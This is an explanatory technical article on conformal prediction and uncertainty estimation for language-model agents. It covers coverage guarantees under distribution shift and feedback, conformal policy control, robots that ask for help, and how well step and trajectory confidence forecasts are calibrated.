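An agent can return a set of answers that is likely to contain the right one, instead of a single answer with a probability attached. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, builds such sets with a guarantee on their coverage, the share of sets that contain the true answer. It works with any model, however badly calibrated, because it relies on the model's past errors rather than its confidence.

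### From 99 past cases to a prediction set

Say a model predicts what a trip will cost, and the agent wants a range that contains the real cost 90% of the time. The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train the model on part of the data, then leave it unchanged.
2. Take 99 other trips, the calibration data, and score each one by the gap between its predicted and real cost.
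3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 40 dollars.
4. For a new trip with a predicted cost of 500 dollars, return every cost within 40 dollars of that, so 460 to 540.

With $n$ calibration scores and an error allowance of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. Here $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The 1 in $n+1$ counts the new trip.

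To prove this, we rank the new trip's score together with the other 99. If the 100 trips are exchangeable, meaning that the data would be equally probable in any order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). With probability 90/100 it is among the 90 lowest, and then it can't exceed the 90th smallest of the other 99, so the range contains the real cost. The proof uses exchangeability only to show that the ranks are equally likely. It assumes nothing about the model's quality, though a bad model produces large scores and therefore wide ranges.

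The 90% is an average over cases, not a guarantee for each one. If nine trips in ten are domestic, the method could cover every domestic trip and no international trip. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 scores, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points across calibration sets.

### When the agent picks the case

Now the agent compares ten flights and books the one with the lowest predicted fare. Assume that all ten cost the same and that the model's errors are independent draws from a bell curve. Each prediction has a 5% chance of being too low by more than the threshold. The range for the booked flight contains the actual fare only if none of the ten predictions is that far too low, which has a probability of $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%.

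Because the agent used the predictions to choose the flight, the booked flight's score is no longer equally likely to have any rank, even though neither the model nor the fares have changed. This is the same selection bias that inflates value estimates, and here it means the proof's only premise no longer holds.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repaired the method for a simpler problem, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Each calibration case gets a weight equal to the likelihood ratio

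$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

so cases that are more common now count for more. The threshold is the score at which the running total of the weights, in order of score, reaches 90% of the whole. The whole includes the new case, whose unknown score goes at the end of the list as if it were infinite.

For example, suppose the calibration data holds 50 short trips and 49 long ones, and every long trip has a larger error than every short trip. The 90th smallest score is then the 40th smallest among the long trips, so the threshold covers 80% of new long trips. If long trips make up 90% of new bookings instead of half, overall coverage falls to 82%. With weights, each short trip counts as 0.2 and each long trip as 1.8. The running total of the weights reaches 90% at the 45th long trip, which raises coverage to 90% for long trips and 91% overall.

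A test on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise gave similar results. Over 5,000 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of unshifted cases and 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting with the true ratios raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%.

Coverage varied more between splits after weighting because unequal weights reduce the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb estimates this size as $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which gives about 60 for the 99 trips above. With more extreme weights, the prediction set can become uninformative. If 99 calibration cases each have weight 1 and the new case has a weight above 11, the new case holds more than 10% of the total weight. The threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every possible answer.

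### Weights for a shift that the data caused

Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the distribution of new inputs doesn't depend on the data, but an agent's inputs do. If one past fare had been different, the model would have been slightly different, and the agent might have looked at other flights. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this dependence feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their example is a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and then uses it to propose better ones.

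Their solution gives each calibration case a ratio of its own. For case $i$, the top of the ratio is the probability that the algorithm would have proposed $X_i$ if it had trained on all the other data plus the new case:

$$w_i \propto \frac{\tilde p\,(X_i;\ \text{data without } i,\ \text{with the new case})}{p(X_i)}.$$

The new case's outcome is unknown, so the calculation runs once for every candidate outcome. In general, this means retraining the model $n+1$ times per candidate, although some simple models need only $n+1$ retrainings in total. Holding out calibration data from training takes much less computation. The model is then fixed with respect to those data, so the ordinary weights are valid for one round.

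This method is practical because the designer knows the algorithm's proposal probabilities, which someone would have to estimate in most other kinds of shift. Fannjiang and colleagues tested it on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, training on 96 to 384 of them and aiming for 90% coverage. For blue fluorescence, coverage never exceeded 92.4%, so the ranges weren't much wider than necessary. But when the algorithm had little data and pursued high predictions most aggressively, many ranges spanned every brightness in the dataset. In a second test, on virus shells for gene therapy, over 17% of the ranges were infinite at the most aggressive setting. An infinite range is probably correct when the algorithm has moved so far from its data, but it doesn't help in choosing a protein.

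An agent repeats this loop many times, and each result changes what it does next. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extended the weights to any number of rounds. Their starting point is a list of all the cases, old and new, with the order removed. The weight of case $i$ is the probability that it came last, given that list:

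$$w_i = \frac{\sum_{\text{orders ending in } i} f(\text{order})}{\sum_{\text{all orders}} f(\text{order})},$$

where $f$ is the probability of the data arriving in that order. If the data are exchangeable, every order is equally probable and all the weights are equal, which gives back the ordinary method. The formula is valid for any joint distribution with a density, so exchangeability was never strictly necessary. It only makes the sum easy.

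The sum is hard to compute because it has so many terms, roughly 52 million with 32 initial cases and five rounds of feedback. Prinster and colleagues therefore keep only the last few rounds, and keeping two leaves about 1,300 terms. The approximation loses the formal guarantee but worked well in their tests. Over ten rounds of protein design with a neural network, versions that kept three or four rounds held their target coverage, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction fell below it. Some ranges were again infinite, which the team could prevent by limiting how far the agent's choices moved from the earlier data.

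These weights all correct for changes in which cases the agent meets, but not for changes in how outcomes depend on inputs. If the agent's own purchases raise the fare for the same flight, that dependence has changed, and the weights no longer guarantee coverage.

### Adjusting the error level as errors arrive

Another approach needs no knowledge of the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error allowance after every outcome:

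$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\alpha_t$ is the allowance used at step $t$, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the allowance by 0.0045, which makes the next set larger. A hit raises the allowance by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

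The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If the allowance falls below zero, the set includes every answer and can't miss, so the allowance rises again. If it goes above one, the set is empty and must miss. The allowance therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Since it changes by $\gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$ each time, the share of misses after $T$ steps, written $\bar e_T$, can't drift far from the target:

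$$|\bar e_T - \alpha| \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

No step of this argument depends on where the data came from, so the bound holds when the agent picks its own cases, when its actions change the outcomes, and even when an opponent picks the data.

The bound is also weak over short runs. With the settings above and a starting allowance of 10%, the right-hand side is $181/T$, so the bound guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after about 18,000 steps. For a 20-step booking, it guarantees nothing. In a 70-step test by Prinster and colleagues, in which the agent chose which examples to label, the adaptive method fell short of its target coverage, while their own weighting method maintained it. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for shorter periods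 without requiring the size of the shift in advance, but these bounds imply coverage only if the scores' distribution is reasonably smooth.

A more serious problem for agents is that the bound covers only the average, so the errors can fall on the steps that matter most. An agent that makes nine fare searches and then one purchase could have a correct set for every search and a wrong one for every purchase, and its error rate would still be exactly 10%. Errors are also likely to fall on purchases because the agent buys when a prediction looks unusually good. Keeping a separate allowance for purchases would fix their average error rate, but the correction would take much longer because purchases are rarer. The method also needs the true answer after each step, which a booking agent often doesn't get.

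### Choosing a policy by its prediction sets

The methods so far describe the uncertainty of a policy that someone else has chosen. Their guarantee no longer holds if they are also used to choose the policy, by computing prediction sets for several policies and deploying the one whose sets look best.

If ten policies make equally accurate predictions, and each has its own 99 calibration scores and a 90% target, some thresholds will be too small and others too large by chance. An agent that deploys the policy with the narrowest prediction ranges selects the threshold most likely to be too small, and coverage falls to about 85%. Coverage falls further when the agent chooses among more policies. The weights for feedback covariate shift don't correct this, because they treat the policy as fixed when its selection also depends on the calibration scores.

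Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, make the choice of policy part of the calibration. They start with a safe policy $\pi_0$, whose rate of violations is known to be within the user's tolerance $\alpha$, and an optimized policy $\pi_t$, which may earn more but whose risk is unknown. Between the two lies a family of policies with a cap $\beta$ on the likelihood ratio:

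$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a \mid x),\ \beta\, \pi_0(a \mid x)\big).$$

Suppose the safe booking policy asks the user a question 90% of the time and books immediately 10% of the time, while the optimized policy asks 20% of the time and books 80%. With $\beta = 2$, both terms are 0.2, so the capped policy asks half the time and books half the time. With $\beta = 4$, it books two times in three, and at $\beta = 8$ and above it is identical to the optimized policy. With a very small $\beta$, it is identical to the safe policy.

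The method tries values of $\beta$ in increasing order. For each, it reweights the safe policy's records to estimate the loss under the capped policy, and it continues as long as

$$\sum_i \tilde w_i(\beta)\, \ell_i + \tilde w_{\max}(\beta)\, B \le \alpha.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss in record $i$ (1 for a violation, 0 otherwise), and the last term adds an imaginary new case with the worst possible loss $B$. If immediate bookings break the user's conditions 15% of the time and questions never do, the optimized policy has a risk of 12%. For a tolerance of 10%, the search ends a little below $\beta = 4$, the value at which the estimated risk without the last term would be exactly 10%.

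To act under the cap, the agent draws an action from the optimized policy, accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta \pi_0 / \pi_t)$, and draws again if it rejects the action. With $\beta = 4$, it accepts every question and half of the immediate bookings, which leaves the required two bookings for every question. This method, called rejection sampling, avoids summing the probabilities of all possible actions, which would be infeasible for a policy that generates text.

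The expected loss is then at most $\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen cap depends on any single record. If swapping one record for another changes the cap by 5% on average, the guarantee loosens from 10% to 14.5%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them by treating all earlier policies as one mixture.

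They tested the approach on three tasks:

- **Medical answers.** A filter removed doubtful claims from answers by GPT-3.5-Turbo, with the aim of limiting the share of false claims among those it kept. This share can rise as the filter gets stricter, if it happens to remove true claims. Standard conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss, can't handle that. An earlier method called Learn Then Test can, but it is more cautious than it needs to be. The new version stayed within the limit at every level tested and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. The task involved a threshold and no policy, so it tests only the underlying calibration.
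- **Choosing data to label.** On three datasets, covering robot arms, airfoils and healthcare use, the learner kept violations of an artificial constraint near its 20% tolerance while its predictions improved. In some cases they became more accurate than without any control.
- **Designing sequences.** A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulation of molecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the rules of the simulation. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because fewer trials went to waste.

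The last result is encouraging about cost, but a tolerance above 60% is far from what most people would call safe. It is acceptable there because a bad proposal wastes only one evaluation.

The method depends on three main assumptions. First, someone must know a policy that is safe at the chosen tolerance. Second, the agent must be able to compute the probability of each action under both policies, which rules out a model whose provider doesn't reveal these probabilities. Third, the environment must be stationary, meaning that the same action in the same situation still has the same risk, and situations arise as often as before. This assumption fails if, for example, an airline changes its cancellation rules. The formula for the cap also prevents the capped policy from taking any action that the safe policy never takes, however good that action might be.

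### A guarantee for each round

A procedure that controls the expected loss can still deploy some policies whose risk is far above the limit. It meets a 10% limit in expectation, for example, if nine deployments in ten have a risk of 5% and the tenth has a risk of 55%. In *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning*, Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) aimed for the stronger condition that the deployed policy's risk exceeds $\alpha$ with probability at most $\delta$ in any given round.

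They estimate the risk of each policy in a finite list and add a safety margin. The margin must cover the largest underestimate in the list, so the agent can pick any policy that passes without reintroducing the selection bias. They find the margin's size by repeatedly multiplying each record's contribution to the estimate by a random number and noting the largest resulting error. If no policy passes, the agent falls back on a safe one. They also replace the mixture approximation with one derived from the exact weights, which take too long to compute directly.

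In 500 simulated runs of breast cancer diagnosis, the method met the limit of a 4% rate of missed cancers with $\delta = 0.1$ and had the lowest risk of the methods compared. It did the same in a stock-picking task and on a set of safety questions. The safety questions used a fixed series of models, so they involved a shift but no feedback.

This guarantee is stronger than that of Conformal Policy Control in that it limits how often a bad policy is accepted, but weaker in that it holds only asymptotically, whereas the Conformal Policy Control bound applies from the first round. It also applies to each round separately, so with $\delta = 0.1$ and independent failures, the chance of exceeding the limit at least once in 20 rounds could be as high as 88%.

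### Robots that ask for help

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a single task. If each prediction set has 90% coverage and misses are independent, all 20 sets in a 20-step task contain the true value only 12% of the time. The union bound adds up the error rates and holds whether or not misses are independent, but guaranteeing 90% coverage for the whole task this way requires an error rate of 0.5% at each step. That takes at least 199 calibration cases, and with exactly 199 the threshold is the largest calibration score, so the sets tend to be very large.

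*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids the union bound by calibrating on whole tasks. In its system, KnowNo, a language model plans for a robot. The model proposes four next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability, and conformal prediction keeps those above a threshold. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person to choose if there are several. For example, it should ask which bowl to use if it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one.

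For tasks with several steps, each calibration example is a complete task, and its score is the lowest probability that the model assigned to the correct option at any step. A task with probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 scores 0.4. With 99 such tasks and a 10% error allowance, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If the lowest probability in a new task reaches the threshold, the probabilities at its other steps do too, so using this threshold at every step gives 90% coverage for the entire task.

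The robot's actions still influence what it sees next, but this no longer invalidates the proof, because only whole tasks have to be exchangeable. Steps within a task can depend on each other in any way. The calibration tasks record what happens when every earlier step was correct. A new task proceeds the same way until a prediction set first misses the correct option, and at that point the task already counts as a failure.

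Ren and colleagues calibrated with 400 scenarios, enough for the guarantee to hold for 99% of the calibration sets they could have drawn, not just on average. In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences. The target success rate was 75%. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options until their probabilities reach a set total. The researchers tuned that rule to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

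| Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Steps with a request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its target with fewer requests, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of the trials. With a weaker model, it asks for help more often. In simpler kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 was biased towards the last two letters, whatever they stood for. It still met the target but asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the stronger PaLM 2.

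The guarantee covers only the plan, not failures in carrying it out, such as a dropped object. It also requires that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the person always answers correctly, and that new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. A booking agent probably can't rely on the person always answering correctly, since a traveller who misread the date in the request may well confirm it when asked.

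## Why calibrated steps do not give a calibrated trajectory

KnowNo calibrates on whole tasks because guarantees for single steps weaken as an agent takes more steps. Similarly, a booking agent can report an accurate probability for every step and still be badly wrong about whether the whole trip will be booked correctly.

Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for steps and for trajectories. For steps, it is ordinary calibration: of the steps given 70%, 70% succeed. For trajectories, let $Y$ be 1 if the whole task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let $\hat R(h_t)$ be an estimate, made after step $t$, of the probability that it will. This estimate is calibrated if, for every value $r$ and at every step $t$ separately,

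$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat R(h_t) = r) = r.$$

The probability at step $t$ applies only to attempts that reach step $t$. An agent whose forecasts are too low at early steps and too high at later ones doesn't meet this definition, even if the errors cancel on average.

### One coin, two steps

Multiplying the step confidences is the obvious way to get a confidence for the whole trajectory, but it can give the wrong one even when every step is calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with one fair coin. Suppose both steps of a task succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. An agent that reports 1/2 for each step is perfectly calibrated, and the product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the agent is still calibrated at each step and the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

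A task's chance of success depends on the number of steps and how their failures overlap, as well as on each step's success rate. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. With the same step success rates, the probability is 0.99 if all the failures occur in the same attempts, because only one attempt in a hundred fails. If no attempt ever contains two failures, the 1% risks add up and the probability is 0.50.

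### How much dependence matters

Multiplication does work with the right factors. Let $q_k$ be the probability that step $k$ succeeds given that all earlier steps did. The probability $R$ that every step succeeds is exactly the product of the $q_k$. Multiplying the ordinary success rates $p_k$ goes wrong to the extent that they differ from the $q_k$, and Lin and colleagues bound the error by

$$\Big|R - \prod_k p_k\Big| \le \sum_{k \ge 2} |q_k - p_k|, \qquad \text{where } q_k = p_k + \rho_k\,\sqrt{\frac{(1-R_{k-1})\,(1-p_k)\,p_k}{R_{k-1}}}.$$

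Here $R_{k-1}$ is the probability that the first $k-1$ steps all succeed, and $\rho_k$ is the correlation between that event and success at step $k$. When both steps succeed on heads, $\rho_2 = 1$ and $q_2 = 1$, because a first success guarantees the second.

The same correlation produces a larger gap between $q_k$ and $p_k$ later in a task, when fewer attempts are still free of errors. For steps with a 99% success rate and a correlation of 0.1, the gap is 0.001 when 99% of attempts are still error-free and 0.008 when only 60% are. The bound also loosens as the correlations grow. In a typical 20-step case, it exceeds 1 once they reach about 0.13, which makes it uninformative.

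Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a household text game with a planner that can work out the remaining moves from any position. They counted a step as wrong if it made the remaining plan longer. For an agent based on Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step success rates gave a 49% chance of no wrong step in the first 20, but the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual rate was 27%. The product was too low because errors clustered in the same attempts.

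Products of *reported* confidences often err in the other direction, because they compound any overconfidence in the steps. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions. Its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions and 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence in the steps contributed 0.468 to the error of the product, while the dependence term was 0.048. For that model, fixing the step confidences would have helped far more than modelling the dependence.

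### Failures that the agent repairs

The probability that *every* step succeeds equals the probability of completing the task only if a failed step can never be repaired. An agent that can retry failed steps may complete the task more often. Suppose a booking needs ten fare searches, and each attempt at a search independently succeeds 90% of the time. All ten searches succeed on the first try 35% of the time. If the agent may retry each failed search once, all ten eventually succeed 90% of the time.

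In ALFWorld, agents often recovered from their first wrong step but still seldom completed the task. After that step, the planner's remaining plan returned to its earlier length in about 60% of the attempts, yet only 10% of these attempts succeeded with Qwen3.5-9B and 8% with Llama-3.1-8B. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 50-step limit, since the agents spent many of those steps undoing the damage. The agents' confidence did not signal the error either, averaging about 85% for the first wrong action.

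One could instead count a step as successful if the task can still succeed after it. The product rule then holds by definition, and in the second coin example, the first step no longer counts as a success when it makes the next one fail. But nobody can observe this label while the agent is running, and estimating it is the original problem.

Another approach, which Lin and colleagues credit to Tran-Truong and Le (2026), treats the agent as moving between a few states until it reaches success or failure. Suppose a search leads to success 80% of the time, to permanent failure 5% of the time, and to another search 15% of the time. The probability of eventual success, $r$, satisfies $r = 0.8 + 0.15r$, so it is about 94%. This method handles retries, but the states are hard to choose because the calculation assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. For example,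 a state called "searching" leaves out whether the agent has the right date.

### Adding up the entropy

Oh and colleagues start from the whole trajectory instead of from step confidences. At turn $i$, the agent takes an action $A_i$. The state $E_i$, which holds the conversation so far and the contents of the database, is updated by a fixed rule, and the user or a tool returns an observation $O_i$. With entropy as the measure of uncertainty $U$, the total is

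$$U(\text{trajectory}) = U(E_0, O_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} \big[\, U(A_i \mid E_{i-1}, O_{i-1}) + U(O_i \mid A_i, E_i) \,\big],$$

where $E_0$ is the task and $O_0$ the user's opening message.

This sum handles dependence between steps correctly. If one fair coin flip decides two steps, the first step adds 1 bit and the second adds nothing. The sum also covers many earlier methods as special cases. A method for single answers keeps one action term, and a method for chains of reasoning keeps several action terms but no observation terms. To make the total useful, Oh and colleagues also require that failed attempts have higher uncertainty on average than successful ones.

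Entropy doesn't meet that requirement in general. Take the user who has a 56% probability of needing JFK, which is 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Suppose the agent asks about the airport in a random half of such cases and otherwise books a cheap flight to Newark. When it asks, the user's answer adds 0.99 bits to the total, and the booking is right. The total is 0.99 bits lower when it doesn't ask, but the booking is wrong 56% of the time. The successful attempts therefore have higher average entropy. Asking reduces the uncertainty about what the user needs, but the total measures how unpredictable the whole path was, so another step can never lower it.

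Oh and colleagues argue that a good measure must give credit for gathering information, which averages over steps don't do. In one part of their tests, such an average fell more sharply near the end of failed attempts than near the end of successful ones.

High entropy can also be harmless because many different trajectories succeed. If eight flights suit the user equally well and the agent picks one at random, the choice adds 3 bits of entropy but no risk of failure. The choice adds no entropy if the agent has misread the date and books the same wrong flight every time, even though the booking always fails. Oh and colleagues list this as an open problem, since high uncertainty at one step can mean either that the agent lacks knowledge or that it has several good options.

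### Three ways to carry uncertainty forward

Researchers have also built scores that combine step uncertainties to rank attempts by risk. These scores aren't probabilities, so researchers usually evaluate them by AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, give more weight to steps at which the agent seems to have strayed from the task:

$$S = \sqrt{\frac{w_1^2 u_1^2 + \dots + w_N^2 u_N^2}{N}}.$$

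$S$ is the score for an attempt with $N$ steps, and $u_i$ measures how improbable the words generated at step $i$ were, on average, under the model's own probabilities. The weight $w_i$ comes from two distances, one between the question and the work so far, and one between the agent's action and its result. A small statistical model, trained on steps that people labelled, uses these distances to classify the agent as on track, somewhat off track or far off track.

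SAUP's AUROC averaged 0.735 across three sets of questions and three language models. The same formula with equal weights averaged 0.668, and using only the last step's uncertainty averaged 0.626. Using the raw distances as weights gave 0.726, so the hand-labelled data added little. On yes-or-no questions that need several facts, SAUP's weights raised the AUROC for the larger Llama 3 model from 0.629 to 0.783, but equal weights did slightly better for GPT-4o on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles.

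Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, add the uncertainty that each decision inherits from earlier ones. If $y_t$ is the decision at step $t$, their total is in essence

$$\sum_t \big[\, H(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) + I(y_t;\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\big].$$

The second term, the inherited part, is the mutual information between a decision and those before it. UProp estimates it by sampling ten complete attempts, with ten alternative decisions at each step. This term is large when the alternatives to earlier decisions looked very different from the decisions the agent made.

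This sum counts shared uncertainty twice. For each decision, the two terms add up to $H(y_t)$, the uncertainty about that decision before any earlier decision is known. The total is therefore the entropy the trajectory would have if all its decisions were independent. If two steps are both determined by the same fair coin flip, the sum is 2 bits, but the true entropy is 1 bit. Duan and colleagues state a theorem that their estimate converges to the trajectory's entropy, but that can't be right when decisions depend on each other.

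UProp can still be a good risk score. On tasks in a Linux system, its AUROC averaged 0.771 over five models, against 0.748 for the best competitor, and leaving out the inherited uncertainty lowered it by 4 to 7 points. The larger drawback is that UProp needs about 1,000 sampled decisions for a ten-step task, and an agent can't repeat a real action, such as buying a ticket, ten times just to estimate its uncertainty.

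*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents RUPA, which replaces the sequence of steps with a graph. Each message, action or tool result is a node, and links join a step to the earlier events it seems to depend on, such as when it repeats an action or responds to an error message. A step's risk is its own uncertainty plus a weighted average of the risk carried over from linked events, with a smaller contribution from the general trend so far. A link's weight shrinks by 20% for each further step back and also depends on the link's type, with repetition links given the highest preset strength.

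Ma and colleagues compared these methods on customer service, command-line and general assistant tasks. The table shows each method's AUROC averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Method | Mean over six models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's output | 0.64 | 0.49 to 0.81 |
| UProp | 0.66 | 0.57 to 0.84 |
| SAUP | 0.67 | 0.52 to 0.84 |
| RUPA | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.86 |

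RUPA had the best average for every model, though UProp clearly beat it with GPT-OSS-120B on the customer service tasks (0.716 to 0.577). The links seem to matter, because replacing them with random ones lowered RUPA's AUROC for one model from 0.718 to 0.681. However, the choice of model affected the AUROC far more than the choice of method did. When Qwen3.5-27B sampled several actions at each step and took the one with the lowest RUPA score, it completed 21% of the command-line tasks, compared with 14% when it used entropy and 11% when it chose at random.

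The length of the attempt may also explain some of these results more simply. Failing agents often run longer, so a score can look predictive merely because it tracks length, as Lin and colleagues warn. None of the three papers lists step count among its baselines.

### Checking forecasts along the way

Lin and colleagues propose the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) to measure the calibration of forecasts made during a task. At each checkpoint, such as every step, the agent forecasts whether the whole task will succeed. TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE of these forecasts pooled across all checkpoints. It compares each forecast with the final outcome of its attempt, so it needs no labels for individual steps. But pooling can hide large errors, because the attempts still running at a late checkpoint are not a fair sample of those that started.

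Suppose 60 of 100 attempts succeed. Fifty succeed before step 20, and of the 50 that reach that step, only 10 go on to succeed. If an agent forecasts a 60% chance of success at both step 1 and step 20, its forecast is right at step 1 but 40 points too high at step 20, because the easy cases have already finished. This is the survivor effect, and it means a calibrated agent has to lower its forecast just because it is still working.

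Now suppose the agent's forecast is a 47% chance of success at both checkpoints. Of the 150 forecasts, 70 (47%) belong to attempts that succeed, so TC-ECE is close to zero. Yet the forecast is 13 points too low at step 1 and 27 points too high at step 20.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the signed gap at each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate of the attempts that reached it. Reporting only the worst step's calibration error is less reliable, because few attempts reach the late steps and their errors look large by chance. With the checkpoints of their first experiment, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically have a worst-step error about 2.2 times its pooled error.

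### Does stated confidence beat counting steps?

The measure was tested on four models. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B played 134 ALFWorld games several times each, with up to 50 steps per attempt. After every step, the model output a probability that the whole task would succeed.

| Model and task | TC-ECE, all checkpoints | Signed gap, early | Signed gap, late |
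|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four models were far too confident late in the task, when a warning would matter most, although Gemini's late figure is based on only 13 checkpoints. Qwen2.5-32B's pooled error combines early forecasts that were too low with late ones that were too high. Correcting its forecasts with a single curve fitted to all checkpoints cut TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged.

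The survivor effect accounts for most of the drift in Qwen2.5-32B. At the first step, its average forecast was about 49%, and 66% of attempts succeeded. By the sixth step, the forecast had fallen only to about 45%, but just 2 of the 15 attempts still running succeeded. Llama did worse, because its forecasts rose from around 60% to more than 80% while the success rate of the remaining attempts fell.

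Lin and colleagues then compared the stated forecasts with a baseline that used only the current step number, and with the running product of the model's step confidences.

| Model and task | Forecast | TC-ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Product of steps | 0.084 | 0.226 | 0.630 |
| | Step number only | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
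| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Product of steps | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.732 |
| | Step number only | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Product of steps | 0.093 | 0.109 | 0.662 |
| | Step number only | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

In ALFWorld, counting steps predicted success better than the stated forecast on every measure. Llama's forecasts ranked attempts worse than chance, because it was more confident at checkpoints of failing attempts than at those of successful ones. Recalibration reduced its TC-ECE to almost zero, but only by turning nearly every forecast into the average success rate, so its AUROC became 0.498, about the same as chance.

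The baseline had an advantage in ALFWorld, where successful attempts finish early and failing ones tend to run to the limit, so the step number helps predict the outcome. It was also fitted to outcomes from the same games, while the models had no such training. On HotpotQA, most attempts took three steps, so the step number was of little use for prediction. Gemini's stated forecasts ranked those attempts better than the baseline did, though they were much worse calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts also ranked them slightly better than the baseline did, but that difference could be due to chance.

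A fair baseline must not use an attempt's final length, because a monitor can't have it while the agent is still running. Adding the final length raised the baseline's AUROC on Qwen2.5-32B's attempts from 0.562 to 0.645.

In ALFWorld, both models were underconfident about their individual steps throughout, and more so towards the end, while their forecasts for the whole task became far too high. A developer who checked only the steps would have adjusted the late forecasts in the wrong direction. It is still unclear whether frontier models make the same mistake on long tasks, because Gemini, the only frontier model in these experiments, took fewer than three steps on average.

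## How well language-model agents predict their own success

Developers can estimate whether an agent will succeed by asking the model for a forecast, looking at the probabilities it gave to the words it wrote, or running the same task several times and checking whether the runs agree.

### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a probability. If an agent's call to a booking tool has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the call's sequence probability is their product, 0.36. Longer calls get lower products just because they are longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 here. Another score uses the entropy over the most likely tokens at each position.

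In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) scored each turn using only the tokens of its action (a tool call or a message to the user), leaving out any reasoning before it. An attempt at a task contains many turns, so their scores have to be combined. If three turns score 0.95, 0.60 and 0.99, the attempt scores 0.95 by its first turn, 0.85 by the average, 0.60 by the minimum and 0.99 by its last turn.

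Token probabilities require no extra computation, but Oh and colleagues note that providers don't consistently reveal them for most frontier models. These probabilities also measure only how sure the model was of its next words, so an agent that has misread the date can still assign high probabilities to the words it writes.

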